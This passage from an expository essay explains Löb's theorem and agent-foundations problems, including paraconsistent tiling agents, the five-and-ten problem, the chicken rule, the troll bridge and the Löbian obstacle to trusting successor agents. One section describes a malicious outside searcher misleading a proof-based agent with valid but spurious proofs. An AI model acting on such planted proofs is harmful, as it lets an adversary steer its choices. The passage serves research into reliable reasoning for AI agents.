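3. Either the porter didn't have the keys, or the porter swapped the boxes.
4. The porter didn't swap the boxes.
5. Either the porter swapped the boxes, or A holds the nickel.

The agent concludes from premises 4 and 5 that A holds the nickel. It then concludes from 1, 2 and 3 that the porter had the keys and swapped the boxes. This contradicts premise 4, so the agent has to withdraw its conclusion about A, but it may already have opened A.

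Withdrawing an answer may be acceptable for a database, but it fits poorly with the acting rule, which makes the agent open a box as soon as it has a proof. The agent could wait until no later contradiction can overturn the conclusion, but in general no mechanical procedure lists the conclusions that will survive. The agent could then no longer act just because it had checked a finite list of lines.

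### Why Löb's argument survives

A designer who accepts these drawbacks still does not get general trust in future proofs. Löb's thirteen-line proof uses neither explosion nor negation, only the diagonal lemma, the derivability conditions, modus ponens and a few rules for "if". So if T proves its own reflection schema, it proves 2+2=5 from one instance, 2+2=6 from another, and every other sentence in the same way. In a classical theory, the instance for 2+2=5 would be enough, because every other sentence would follow by explosion.

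Line 8 of the proof depends on a rule that some logics do reject. Lines 6 and 7 are

□L → (□□L→□P) and □L → □□L.

Löb's argument derives □L→□P by using the assumption □L twice but counting it once. This is permitted by contraction, the rule that A→B follows from A→(A→B). The relevance logic R rejects explosion but keeps contraction and modus ponens. If a theory based on R satisfies the derivability conditions, Löb's argument works in it unchanged.

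A paradox Haskell Curry published three years after the lectures seems to support Turing's first objection to Wittgenstein. The sentence "if this sentence is true, then P" leads to P, whatever P is, without passing through a contradiction. Replacing "true" with "provable" gives the sentence L in Löb's proof.

In 2015, a contributor to the Alignment Forum nevertheless tried to use a paraconsistent logic to let an agent trust its own system. *Paraconsistent tiling agents*, a very early draft about agents that build successors of their own design, proposed PA⋆, an LP-based version of arithmetic that was supposed to prove its own reflection schema. The agent takes an action a as soon as PA⋆ proves a→G, where G is its goal.

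A commenter asked which step of Löb's proof fails in PA⋆. The author replied that some step must fail, since LP doesn't prove everything and the schema holds, but found this answer unsatisfying and could only guess which step it was. If the arrow means "not P, or Q", modus ponens fails. But then the schema is useless to the agent, because it may know □P and □P→P and still be unable to conclude P.

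The author also hoped to use the conditional of RM3, another three-valued logic, which does obey modus ponens, and expected a schema equating each sentence with its own truth to hold for it. The schema can't hold, because RM3's conditional has contraction, which lets a proof use the same assumption twice, and the author notes that any such conditional is subject to Curry's paradox. Take a sentence F that is only false. In RM3, "if X, then F" is false when X is true or both true and false, and true when X is only false. Curry's sentence, "if this sentence is true, then F", would therefore be false if it were true or both, and true if it were false, so none of the three values fits. That leaves conditionals that have modus ponens but lack contraction. An arithmetic built on one of these would lose many ordinary proofs, because mathematicians constantly use the same assumption twice.

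Another commenter asked whether there is any class of sentences, perhaps the Π1 sentences, for which every theorem of PA⋆ must be true. The commenter didn't expect this to hold for Π1 sentences, and the five-line argument above shows why. It concludes that T is inconsistent, which is fatal for a classical theory but permitted in PA⋆. PA⋆ could prove both that a program never opens box B and that it opens box B at step 12, and the program might then open it. An agent that tolerates contradictions therefore loses the one guarantee that consistency gives, which is that its Π1 theorems are true.

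The draft suggested that the agent could react on noticing a contradiction. A commenter objected that the agent as described doesn't notice anything, since it simply acts on a proof of a→G. The commenter proposed a stricter test, under which PA⋆ would have to prove

(a→G) and not (a→¬G),

but suspected that it is hard to say "consistently" in a paraconsistent logic. The author thought the test might work, because it requires G to be only true. With LP's own conditional, it doesn't. Let a be true and G both. Then a→G is both, a→¬G is both, and so is the negation of a→¬G. Both halves of the test pass, although a→¬G passes too. The agent could satisfy the stricter test and take the action while PA⋆ also proved that the action defeats its goal.

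## How missing self-trust distorts a choice between actions

Even if T is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent can still choose badly if it looks for theorems about its own actions. The agent with the two boxes didn't look for such theorems. "A is better than B" is a statement about the boxes, and T can prove it without proving which one the agent will open.

Other choices require statements about the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box, which always holds a thousand dollars. A predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it foresees that the agent will take both. The closed box's contents depend on what the agent does, so the agent needs sentences such as "if this agent takes only the closed box, it gets a million". *A model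 of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) adapts the design from *What a reduction of “could” could look like* to this puzzle, so the agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest amount. This method is now usually called proof-based decision theory.

### Five nickels or ten

An agent can take one of two boxes, one holding five nickels and the other ten. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how a proof-based agent can end up taking the five. The agent gets an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether T proves a given sentence, so that limits on search time don't matter. "Taking 5" and "taking 10" mean taking the box with that many nickels, and the agent's program is as follows.

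1. For taking 5, ask whether T proves "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5", then ask the same about getting 10 and getting 0. Record the first amount for which the answer is yes.
2. For taking 10, do the same, but ask about getting 0 first, then 5, then 10.
3. Take the box with the higher recorded amount.

In classical logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the agent takes 5, the sentence "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true. The agent can then take 5 because it has proved that sentence, while the sentence is true because the agent takes 5. Löb's theorem turns this circle into an actual proof of the sentence.

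1. T proves "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5" from the description of the boxes. The agent asks about this amount first, so T also proves that the agent records 5 for taking 5.
2. Suppose T proves "the agent takes 5".
3. The agent takes only one box, so T proves "the agent does not take 10".
4. T therefore proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", because it refutes the first half of this conditional.
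5. The agent asks about this amount first, so it records 0 for taking 10.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes 5.
7. T can carry out lines 2 to 6 itself, so it proves "if T proves that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 5".
8. By Löb's theorem, T proves "the agent takes 5".

Line 8 makes the supposition in line 2 true, so lines 3 to 6 describe what actually happens, and the agent leaves ten nickels behind. Everything T has proved along the way is true, including the sentence that taking 10 yields nothing, which is true because the agent doesn't take 10. The proof of that sentence is spurious, meaning that it is valid but exists only because the agent will not take the action.

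A stronger theory doesn't help, because the derivation works for any T that contains PA and the description of the boxes. An agent using PA + Con(PA) would also take the five.

### Which proof comes first

Lines 1 and 5 go from "T proves this" to "the agent records this". Benson-Tilsen marks these as the steps that one can't always carry out, because they assume that T can prove a fact about the agent's search order, namely that the agent will find any proof of "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" before any proof that taking 10 yields another amount. If the program checked the amount 10 before 0, the agent would record the right amount and take the ten nickels.

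Popular versions of the argument sometimes hide this assumption. A reader complains in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* about an agent that searches for a proof of just one sentence, "taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 0". Such an agent either takes 5 or searches forever, so its failure to take 10 is unsurprising. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to Benson-Tilsen's agent, which searches for proofs about every amount for both boxes and could take either.

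An agent that goes through proofs one by one, without an oracle, may well be safe in a case this simple. The correct sentence about taking 10 can be proved from the description of the boxes in a few lines, while the spurious proof requires reasoning about the agent's whole program. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* concedes that such an agent will probably find the right proof first, but nothing guarantees it, and the risk of finding the spurious proof first grows as the agent's world becomes more complicated.

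Someone else may also choose which proof the agent sees first. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from an outside searcher. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action; otherwise it works out the answer for itself. Using a small checker to verify proofs from an untrusted source worked well for theorems about fixed facts, but it fails here because a malicious searcher can mislead the agent with a valid but spurious proof. The searcher only has to pick a suitable one from several true conditionals, and the agent then keeps that conditional true by acting on the proof.

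### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov found a remedy in 2011, and Slepnev made it the first step of his agent's program. Before comparing amounts, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other.

An agent with a consistent theory never has to use this reckless-looking rule. Suppose an agent has no oracle and searches up to some limit.

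1. Suppose it finds a proof that it will not take 10.
2. By the chicken rule, it takes 10.
3. This run of its program is a finite computation, so T can go through it step by step and prove that the agent takes 10.
4. T then proves both that the agent takes 10 and that it does not. So T is inconsistent.

If T is consistent, the agent therefore finds no such proof within its limit. The chicken rule also prevents proofs of spurious amounts. T proves "if the agent takes 10, it gets 10" from the description of the boxes. If the agent could also prove "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", the two would together imply "the agent does not take 10", which the rule excludes. The search for predictions about the agent must go slightly further than the search for amounts, so that it covers this combined proof. The agent finds only the correct amounts and takes the ten nickels. By the same reasoning, Slepnev's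 agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and gets the million.

With an oracle, consistency is no longer enough, because T can't always verify that the oracle's answer is no. Let T be PA + ¬Con(PA) plus a description of the original boxes, one with a nickel and one lethal. The agent asks first whether T proves that the agent won't open A, then whether T proves that the agent won't open B. T proves that T is inconsistent, so it proves that the oracle will answer yes to the first question and that the agent will open A. T therefore proves that the agent won't open B. But T is consistent, so the oracle answers no to the first question. It answers yes to the second, and the agent opens B, the lethal box. Slepnev originally wrote that a T that triggers the rule must be inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected.

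### What the rule leaves open

Benson-Tilsen looked for a less drastic method. An agent that knows its own search order gets the effect of the chicken rule if its first question about each action is whether that action yields the highest possible amount. If T proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that this action yields the highest amount, and the agent would then take an action proved to yield that amount. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best result whatever the boxes contain. If the agent's first question about some action concerns a lower amount, the boxes can be filled so that this action is the best one and the agent still refuses it, as in the five-and-ten problem.

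Benson-Tilsen is unhappy with this rule because the agent deliberately undermines its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule.

The sentences that survive the chicken rule also have an odd basis. An agent with an oracle, a sound T and the chicken rule takes the ten nickels, but T can't prove that the agent won't take the five, so T has models in which the agent does. T's genuine theorems also hold in those models, and they would lead the agent to take the ten. It can take the five only because the model contains a nonstandard "proof" that it won't, which sets off the chicken rule. So when the agent works out what would happen if it took the five, it is in effect considering cases in which it does so because of a bogus proof. This is harmless as long as the amount depends only on the box, but it causes trouble when someone pays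 attention to the agent's reasons.

### The troll bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post by Abram Demski, introduces such a person. The agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can also take a worse route through the stream. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. In the first version, the payoffs are:

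| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | +10 |
| The agent does not cross | 0 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |

The agent's theory is PA, which can describe both programs. Demski's agent compares every amount it can prove for each action, but since staying certainly yields 0, the agent here only needs to check whether PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". If PA proves this, the agent crosses; otherwise it stays. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can formalize the following argument.

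1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Suppose the agent crosses.
3. By its program, the agent crosses only if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". So PA proves this too.
4. By lines 1 and 3, PA proves that crossing would yield two different amounts. So PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. By line 3 and the third derivability condition, PA proves that it proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". PA also knows the program, so it proves that the agent crosses.
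6. By lines 4 and 5, PA is inconsistent.
7. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
8. Lines 3 to 7 used the supposition that the agent crosses. Without it, what remains is "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", which is P.
9. So if PA proves P, then P. PA has now proved □P→P.
10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

If the agent crossed, line 3 would hold, and together with P it would make PA inconsistent, as in lines 4 to 6. PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, so the agent stays. It gets 0, even though the bridge would have held.

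The order of the two suppositions matters. Demski's post first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem while that supposition is still open. A commenter objected that this isn't allowed in general and is the mistake behind the puzzle about 2=1. In the proof above, line 8 removes the supposition about crossing, so no supposition is open when Löb's theorem is applied.

The chicken rule doesn't help here, because the agent already does what the rule requires. If PA proved that the agent won't cross, it would also prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross. So PA can't prove that the agent won't cross, but it still proves P.

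### Is the refusal sane?

Several readers saw nothing wrong with the agent. One restated the argument that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. This correctly proves that the agent can't cross if PA is consistent. For the agent to cross, PA would have to prove that the agent crosses and gets 10, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

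Demski accepts that an agent needing proof before it acts can't be expected to use a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own theory. But Demski objects to P. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it is certain of an explosion. It also reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

Demski illustrated the flaw in this reasoning with a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player reflects that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, and concludes that the move must be bad. Demski argued that the player should work out what the move leads to before using it as evidence of playing badly. The reader replied that the player's reasoning is fine for someone whose skill varies from day to day. Demski eventually conceded that a dumb-looking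 move can be good evidence of dumb moves to come, but maintained that it's crazy to call a move dumb *only because* one would play badly after making it. Demski also allowed that the proof-based agent may not be making this mistake, since it has an independent reason to think that crossing would be dumb, namely that it can't know crossing is safe.

Another commenter thought P was the right conclusion for an observer, since anyone who knows the program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But while deciding, the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed, and Eisenstat gives much the same diagnosis in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where the original example appeared without a troll. The argument goes from the agent's action back to the success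 of its proof search, although the search causes the action. In a causal model, one can cut the link between an action and its causes before working out the action's effects. Eisenstat points out that logic has no good equivalent yet.

Other critics reject the proof itself. One argues that if PA is inconsistent, mathematics is in ruins, and if PA is consistent, one may not suppose that PA proves P and that the agent crosses anyway. On this view, any proof that passes through "PA is inconsistent" is suspect. Demski replied that supposing something doesn't commit anyone to it. For example, to prove "if X, then not not X", one supposes X, then supposes not X, and derives a contradiction. A logic that forbade the second supposition would lose this proof and many others.

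The critic also offered a parody that replaces "it gets −10" in P with "1=2". The same argument, using Löb's theorem, then seems to show that crossing would make 1 equal 2. Demski replies that the parody establishes only "if the agent crosses, PA *proves* that 1=2", while applying Löb's theorem requires the version without "PA proves". In the original argument, the troll closes this gap because it blows up the bridge if there is a proof of a contradiction, and the agent then gets −10. I find it hard to see what is left of the objection after this reply.

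The stronger objection concerns the agent's program. In Demski's version, the agent stays by default if no proof recommends crossing. A commenter named Stuart noticed that the argument fails if the default is to cross, since crossing no longer shows that the agent has proved anything. Demski replied by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to control the consistency of PA, though it still rejects crossing on circular grounds. Demski hadn't checked this variant in detail, and a troll that changes with every program is less convincing than one with a fixed rule.

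### Two ways to get across

If the problem is that the agent can't prove Con(PA), a designer could add Con(PA) as an axiom and let the agent search for proofs in PA + Con(PA). Whether this works depends on what the troll checks.

If the troll still checks PA, the agent has a very short proof that crossing yields 10, because PA is consistent by the new axiom. The agent crosses, and since PA is in fact consistent, it gets the 10.

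If the troll checks PA + Con(PA) instead, the ten-line derivation applies again, with "provable in PA + Con(PA)" in place of "provable in PA", so the agent does not cross. Adding an axiom for the consistency of PA + Con(PA) lets the agent cross this troll's bridge, but not the bridge of a troll that checks the resulting theory. The bookmaker's series of machines had the same structure, except that the agent there merely failed to prove that the next bet was good, whereas at the bridge it proves that the next crossing would be a disaster.

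A self-trust axiom that covered the whole theory, including the axiom itself, would make the theory inconsistent. The agent would then find a proof that crossing yields 10, and it would cross. The troll would blow up the bridge because the agent's theory really would be inconsistent.

The other repair changes the rule for acting and leaves the axioms alone. It came up when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place, used *New report* (2015) to announce Patrick LaVictoire's primer on Löb's theorem. A reader asked why an agent couldn't just reason on the assumption that its own decisions are reliable, without ever having to prove it.

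The reply was that this leads to an inconsistent system, but another commenter pointed out that the proposal has two readings. On the harmless reading, the agent acts when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then this action is good". PA proves that if PA is consistent, crossing the bridge yields 10, so the agent crosses and survives. But PA proves "if PA is consistent, then X" exactly when PA + Con(PA) proves X, so this is equivalent to the first repair. A troll that checks PA + Con(PA) also stops this agent.

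On the other reading, the assumption covers all of the agent's reasoning, including whatever it derives from the assumption. The assumption then behaves like the sentence A from Koskensilta's example. Because PA refutes A, it proves "if A, then this action is good" for every action, so the agent could justify crossing the bridge, staying off it or opening the lethal box.

### An agent that can take a risk

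Most people who cross a bridge haven't proved that it will hold, but they think it probably will. An agent that assigns probabilities should be able to do the same, so one might expect it to cross if it considers PA very likely to be consistent. With a one per cent risk of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 on average, compared with 0 for staying.

Demski shows that this doesn't help an agent that judges an action by what it expects *given* that it takes the action. The agent gives probability 0 to anything its theory refutes, and it can't calculate an expectation given something with probability 0, so it needs a version of the chicken rule. Its program is as follows.

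1. If crossing has probability 0, cross.
2. If staying has probability 0, stay.
3. Otherwise take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay if they are equal.

This time the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of line 1. The agent's theory can again formalize reasoning about the program. Suppose the theory proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Line 3 can't be the reason, because given that proof the expected payoff of crossing is −10. So the agent crossed because of line 1, the troll blew up the bridge, and crossing did yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves outright that crossing yields −10, so the agent becomes certain of it and doesn't cross.

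The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it has concluded that crossing means an explosion and so sees no possible gain to weigh against the loss. Demski therefore regards this refusal as a much clearer mistake than the proof-based agent's, and I agree, because this agent can act without a proof.

Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory, which judges actions by what they would be evidence of. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Similarly, the agent at the bridge treats crossing as a sign of a fault in its own reasoning.

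The agent may not be able to learn from experience that the bridge is safe. Agents usually learn by trying actions at random now and then, but a random crossing isn't a crossing for a good reason either, so the troll may blow up the bridge whenever the agent experiments. If it does, the argument still holds. Demski reports that an agent using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences, may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and never crosses again. (The post omits the proof of this case.) A simple learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this outcome if it starts out confident enough to cross, since nothing forces it to conclude that crossing is bad.

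In the discussion, Demski favours letting experience overrule the proof. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges could expect this one to hold, even though its theory proves that crossing yields −10. The agent would have to give up the principle that its expectations about an action must match whatever it can prove about that action. Demski accepts this because agents that keep the principle refuse to cross because of the troll.

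### Agents that search only so far

Real agents don't know everything that their theory proves. One reader objected on these grounds that the argument depends on what □ means. If □P means "PA proves P", an agent with limited time may never have seen the proof and might cross because crossing seems likely to go well, so the step from "PA proves P" to "the agent expects −10" fails. If □P means "the agent can find a proof of P", that step works, but a limited search finds only finitely many theorems, whereas Löb's theorem was about systems that contain all of PA.

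Demski answered that the second meaning is the right one, and that a limited prover using PA can still establish a form of Löb's theorem about itself. Andrew Critch proved such a theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. It requires further assumptions, because a limited search may miss the proof it needs. So the argument doesn't automatically apply to every agent with limited time, and the objection is correct to that extent. Another reader suggested that the agent could stop thinking once a line of thought looked dangerous. Demski replied that the Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other estimates were any good.

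Eisenstat had already analyzed the proof-based agent with a limit on proof length. In the original example, one action yields 5, and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the risky action only if it finds a proof, of length at most n, that this action yields 10. PA has a proof that the risky action would yield 0, and the length of this proof grows only logarithmically in n. PA also has a proof that the risky action would yield 10, which traces the agent's program and shows that the agent doesn't take that action. But every proof that it would yield 10 is longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found one and taken the action.

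This result is also a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could separate an action's genuine consequences from spurious ones. The rough idea was that a genuine consequence should have a much shorter proof, but in Eisenstat's example the short proof supports the wrong consequence.

Demski calls this a catch-22. An agent without the chicken rule is open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but an agent with the rule, or with random exploration in its place, refuses to cross the bridge. Solving this would probably require a general account of what would happen if a program did something that it doesn't do. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the idea about proof lengths with a new measure of distance between statements, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too.

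## Relying on the proofs of a future self or a successor

An agent that acts on each proof as soon as it finds one doesn't need a general view about whether proofs can be trusted. It needs one when it will rely on proofs that it finds later or that another machine finds. If the agent will meet new boxes next week, or builds a second machine and sends it away, it has to decide now whether to trust proofs it can't check because they don't exist yet.

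### Why keep the prover?

One exchange under *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* is about replacing the agent's prover with a random guesser that needs little computation. A commenter thought the agent could deduce that a guesser would choose badly, but the post's author held that the agent would first have to assert □P→P.

The price of that assertion becomes clear when the agent doesn't yet know what is in the boxes. Call next week's boxes C and D. To know today that its verdict will be right, whichever way it goes, the agent needs two sentences:

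- If T proves that C is better than D, then C is better than D.
- If T proves that D is better than C, then D is better than C.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves both sentences, it also proves that C is better than D and that D is better than C, so it is inconsistent. A consistent T can prove at most one of the sentences, and only if it already proves the verdict in that sentence.

Another commenter argued that the prover should be no worse than the guesser, because T can prove that the guesser produces falsehoods but, at least if T is sound, can't prove this about the prover. The author agreed, but pointed out that making correct deductions takes energy. If the prover costs a nickel a week to run, being no worse than the guesser doesn't justify the expense. The agent would have to know that its proofs earn more than a nickel a week, so it would again have to know that they are mostly right.

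The agent with the two boxes would keep its prover anyway. Its program makes a change only if it finds a proof that the change is better, and T can't prove that switching to the guesser is better without first proving which box is better. The agent therefore does nothing, which leaves the prover in place. When the choice is whether to build a new machine, doing nothing means not building it, and the lack of self-trust becomes a disadvantage.

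### An agent that could use a helper

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent builds a successor with the same design as itself, which builds another, like tiles across a floor. The agent has a goal G and takes an action a only if T proves "if a, then G".

Suppose a warehouse holds many numbered boxes, some containing nickels and some lethal. T's description of the warehouse includes a formula that determines which boxes are lethal, but applying it to each box takes a long calculation. The agent has no time to do these calculations, so it considers building a successor. Let Safe(n) be the sentence "box n is not lethal", and let G be "the successor never opens a lethal box". The successor also uses T. It opens box n as soon as it finds a proof of Safe(n), and otherwise leaves the box shut.

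Before building the successor, the first agent has to prove G. It can read the successor's program, so it might try this argument.

1. Suppose the successor opens box n.
2. Then T proves Safe(n), because the successor opens no other boxes.
3. If T proves Safe(n), then box n is safe.
4. So box n is safe.

Line 3 is the sentence □Safe(n)→Safe(n), and T proves it only for boxes that it already proves safe. If box 7 is lethal, for example, a sound T can't prove line 3 for it, because by Löb's theorem T would then also prove that box 7 is safe. No other argument for G can avoid line 3. The successor opens exactly the boxes that T proves safe, so G is the same statement as line 3 for all boxes.

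The first agent therefore doesn't build the successor, even though the successor would never open a lethal box if T is sound. This is the Löbian obstacle. If the successor's search were limited, G would be provable in principle, but the obvious method would require the first agent to carry out the successor's whole search itself.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post that disputes the importance of this result, gives a more general version of the argument. The first agent doesn't know what its successor will prove, so it seems to need □P→P for every sentence P. The post calls this assumption too pessimistic. It may be, but the warehouse example doesn't depend on it, because the successor there acts on only one kind of sentence and the proof still fails.

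### A successor that nobody can predict

The first agent could avoid the general claim if it predicted each of the successor's actions. It would prove that the successor will open box 12, prove that box 12 is safe, and go on to the next box. But then it would do all the calculations it was supposed to hand over. Prediction gets harder if the successor learns things as it acts. With twenty yes-or-no observations, the first agent would have to work through more than a million possible histories.

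Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this situation in *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, a report MIRI released in January 2015. They ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are, in the abstract's words, "far more intelligent than the current reasoner". "Vingean" refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought a writer could not foresee what a mind much greater than the writer's own would do. In chess, for example, anyone who could predict a better player's every move could play just as well.

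People form sensible expectations about players whose moves they can't predict. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and from this they concluded that it was trying to win and was good at it.

In the theory of tiling agents, this becomes a restriction on proofs. The first agent may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers ("for every" and "for some"). Its proof may include "For every n, if the successor opens box n, then box n is safe", but not "The successor will open box 12". However, Löb's theorem prevents the first agent from proving the permitted sentence.

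Deep Blue's programmers had an easier task than the first agent. They were reasoning about a program that could only play chess, and they didn't require a formal proof before switching it on. The first agent has to reason about a machine that can prove everything the agent can, and its rule allows it to act only when it has a proof.

### Each successor a little weaker

The first agent *can* build a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA plus the description of the warehouse, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom Con(T₀), and T₂ be T₁ plus Con(T₁). Safe(n) and G are Π1 sentences, which state that every number passes some mechanical check. A consistent theory proves only true sentences of this kind, so an agent whose theory contains Con(T₀) can trust what T₀ proves about the boxes.

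1. The first agent uses T₂ and considers building a second agent that uses T₁. The second agent may open boxes or build a third agent, but it does either only if T₁ proves that no lethal opening will follow. Because T₂ contains Con(T₁), it proves that T₁ is right about this. The first agent builds the second.
2. The second agent uses T₁ and considers building a third agent that uses T₀. Because T₁ contains Con(T₀), it proves that the third agent will open only safe boxes. The second agent builds the third.
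3. The third agent uses T₀ and considers building a fourth that also uses T₀. It would have to prove that the fourth agent never opens box 7, the lethal one. This implies that T₀ doesn't prove Safe(7), and therefore that T₀ is consistent. T₀ can't prove its own consistency, so the third agent opens the boxes itself.

A designer who wants a thousand generations can start with a thousand consistency axioms, but each generation uses one up. For goals that are not Π1 sentences, the designer would have to stack reflection schemas instead, and each generation would use up one of those too.

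"Weaker" here refers only to what the theory proves. The third agent may run on much faster hardware than the first and find proofs that the first would never have reached, but its theory lacks certain theorems, such as Con(T₀). The third agent could still build a helper that uses only a fixed finite list of PA's axioms, because PA proves that each finite part of PA is reliable. That helper's theory would be even weaker.

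Anyone who wants successors to improve on their predecessors needs the opposite. An agent that uses T₀ can't justify building one that uses T₁, even though T₁ is sound if T₀ is.

### A lemma on a screen

The gap also appears between an agent and a machine that already exists. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a LessWrong post from a MIRI workshop, describes an AI that reasons in PA and comes across a theorem prover that also uses PA. The AI establishes that the prover displays a lemma only after proving it. The prover then displays a useful lemma A without its proof. The AI can prove □A, but it can't infer A from this in PA because it lacks □A→A. If the prover had displayed the whole proof, the AI could have checked it and used the lemma.

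By this standard, the AI can't rely on its own notes either. A commenter described a program that finds a proof of X, saves only the message "a proof of X exists", and then restarts. It is unclear whether the message counts as the program's own reasoning or someone else's. The program may accept X on Saturday because it accepted X on Friday, and on Friday because it accepted X on Thursday. Someone could also have planted the message. Only the proof itself would distinguish these cases, and checking an old proof of one's own is about as much work as checking a stranger's.

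A parable in the post illustrates the problem with letting an AI accept whatever a reasoner of its own kind has proved. A young mathematician cites a surprising theorem that she heard from her thesis advisor. She has made sure that her advisor uses the same system of reasoning as she does and states only what the advisor has proved. The advisor heard the theorem from her own advisor, after the same precautions, and so on through a human history with no beginning. Each of them accepts the theorem because she counts the previous person's acceptance as a proof, even though nobody has ever proved it.

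If each advisor had to use a weaker system than the student, the author expects that the chain would have to stop at someone who had really proved the theorem, but admits having no formal proof of this. A commenter suggested that over an infinite history somebody would surely have noticed a false theorem. Another replied that the advisors stand for fixed algorithms, which can't question their results. The author guesses that Yudkowsky would object that the trouble arises only in infinitely large worlds, and replies that ordinary mathematics can describe such worlds, so a theory that was wrong about them could turn the story into a proof of 0=1. Löb's theorem itself doesn't need an infinite past, since the self-referential sentence L serves the same purpose in a few lines.

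As one commenter pointed out, it is easier to set up trust in predecessors than in successors. In a sequence of advisors, the first proves theorems in some formal system, and each later one has an axiom saying that the previous one is reliable, so the theories become stronger over time. A tiling agent, however, has to vouch for the machines that come after it, for any number of generations.

### A belief from outside the logic

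*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions the requirement that an agent prove its own logic sound. Even without Löb's theorem, we can see that no formal system can establish that its symbols match the world. A chess program that has never been told about castling will draw wrong conclusions about some games, however good its logic is. The author compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, in which people have no purely logical grounds for expecting the world to bear out their inferences but reason anyway. The author concludes that every agent must believe, outside its logic L, that L is sound. Since this belief concerns proofs in L from any source, it should also cover the successor's proofs.

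The first critic in the comments was Abram Demski, whose troll bridge problem also depends on a missing proof of consistency. He asked what the agent does with its belief that L is sound. If the agent adopts the belief as an axiom, its logic becomes L', which is L plus "L is sound". It can then trust successors that use L, but not successors that share the belief and so use L'. If the belief never enters the agent's reasoning, the agent runs the same program as before and still refuses to build a successor.

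Turning the belief into an axiom makes L' inconsistent if the axiom covers the new system itself, as Self-PA's does, but an axiom like PA+1's does not automatically do so. The post's author originally thought that any such axiom would make L' inconsistent, but accepted the correction when Demski pointed out the difference.

When pressed for a design, the author proposed that both agents have the larger logic L' but accept only proofs in L. This works for proofs that an agent has already seen, but so did the original design. If the first agent acts only on proofs in L, it can't justify building a successor whose proofs it hasn't seen, because the justification uses "L is sound". If it makes an exception for itself and acts on a proof in L', it can build a successor that is restricted to L, which is one step down the descending chain.

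The dispute was partly about the word "trust". The author meant accepting the proofs that a successor produces, and treated whether the successor would *act* on them properly as a separate problem. Demski meant handing over an important task. Years later, Demski returned to the thread, admitted to having insisted too stubbornly on one definition, and recalled that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim only that Löb's theorem *naively* seems to present an obstacle.

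The most useful idea in the exchange is Demski's distinction between the rules an agent follows and the statements it endorses. A chess program follows the rules of chess, but it contains no statement that they are the right rules. An agent that reasons in T follows T's rules in the same way, and if it is consistent, it can never endorse all the rules it follows.

A rule can be harmless where the matching statement is fatal. Suppose the designer adds the rule "once you have proved □P, infer P". If T is 1-consistent, the rule yields no new theorems, because whenever T proves □P, a proof of P exists. The rule would let the AI in front of the screen use its lemma, provided that what it saw there was accurate. But the agent at the warehouse has no theorem of the form □Safe(n). It only supposes that its successor will prove Safe(n), and the rule applies only to theorems, so the agent needs the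 statement □Safe(n)→Safe(n).

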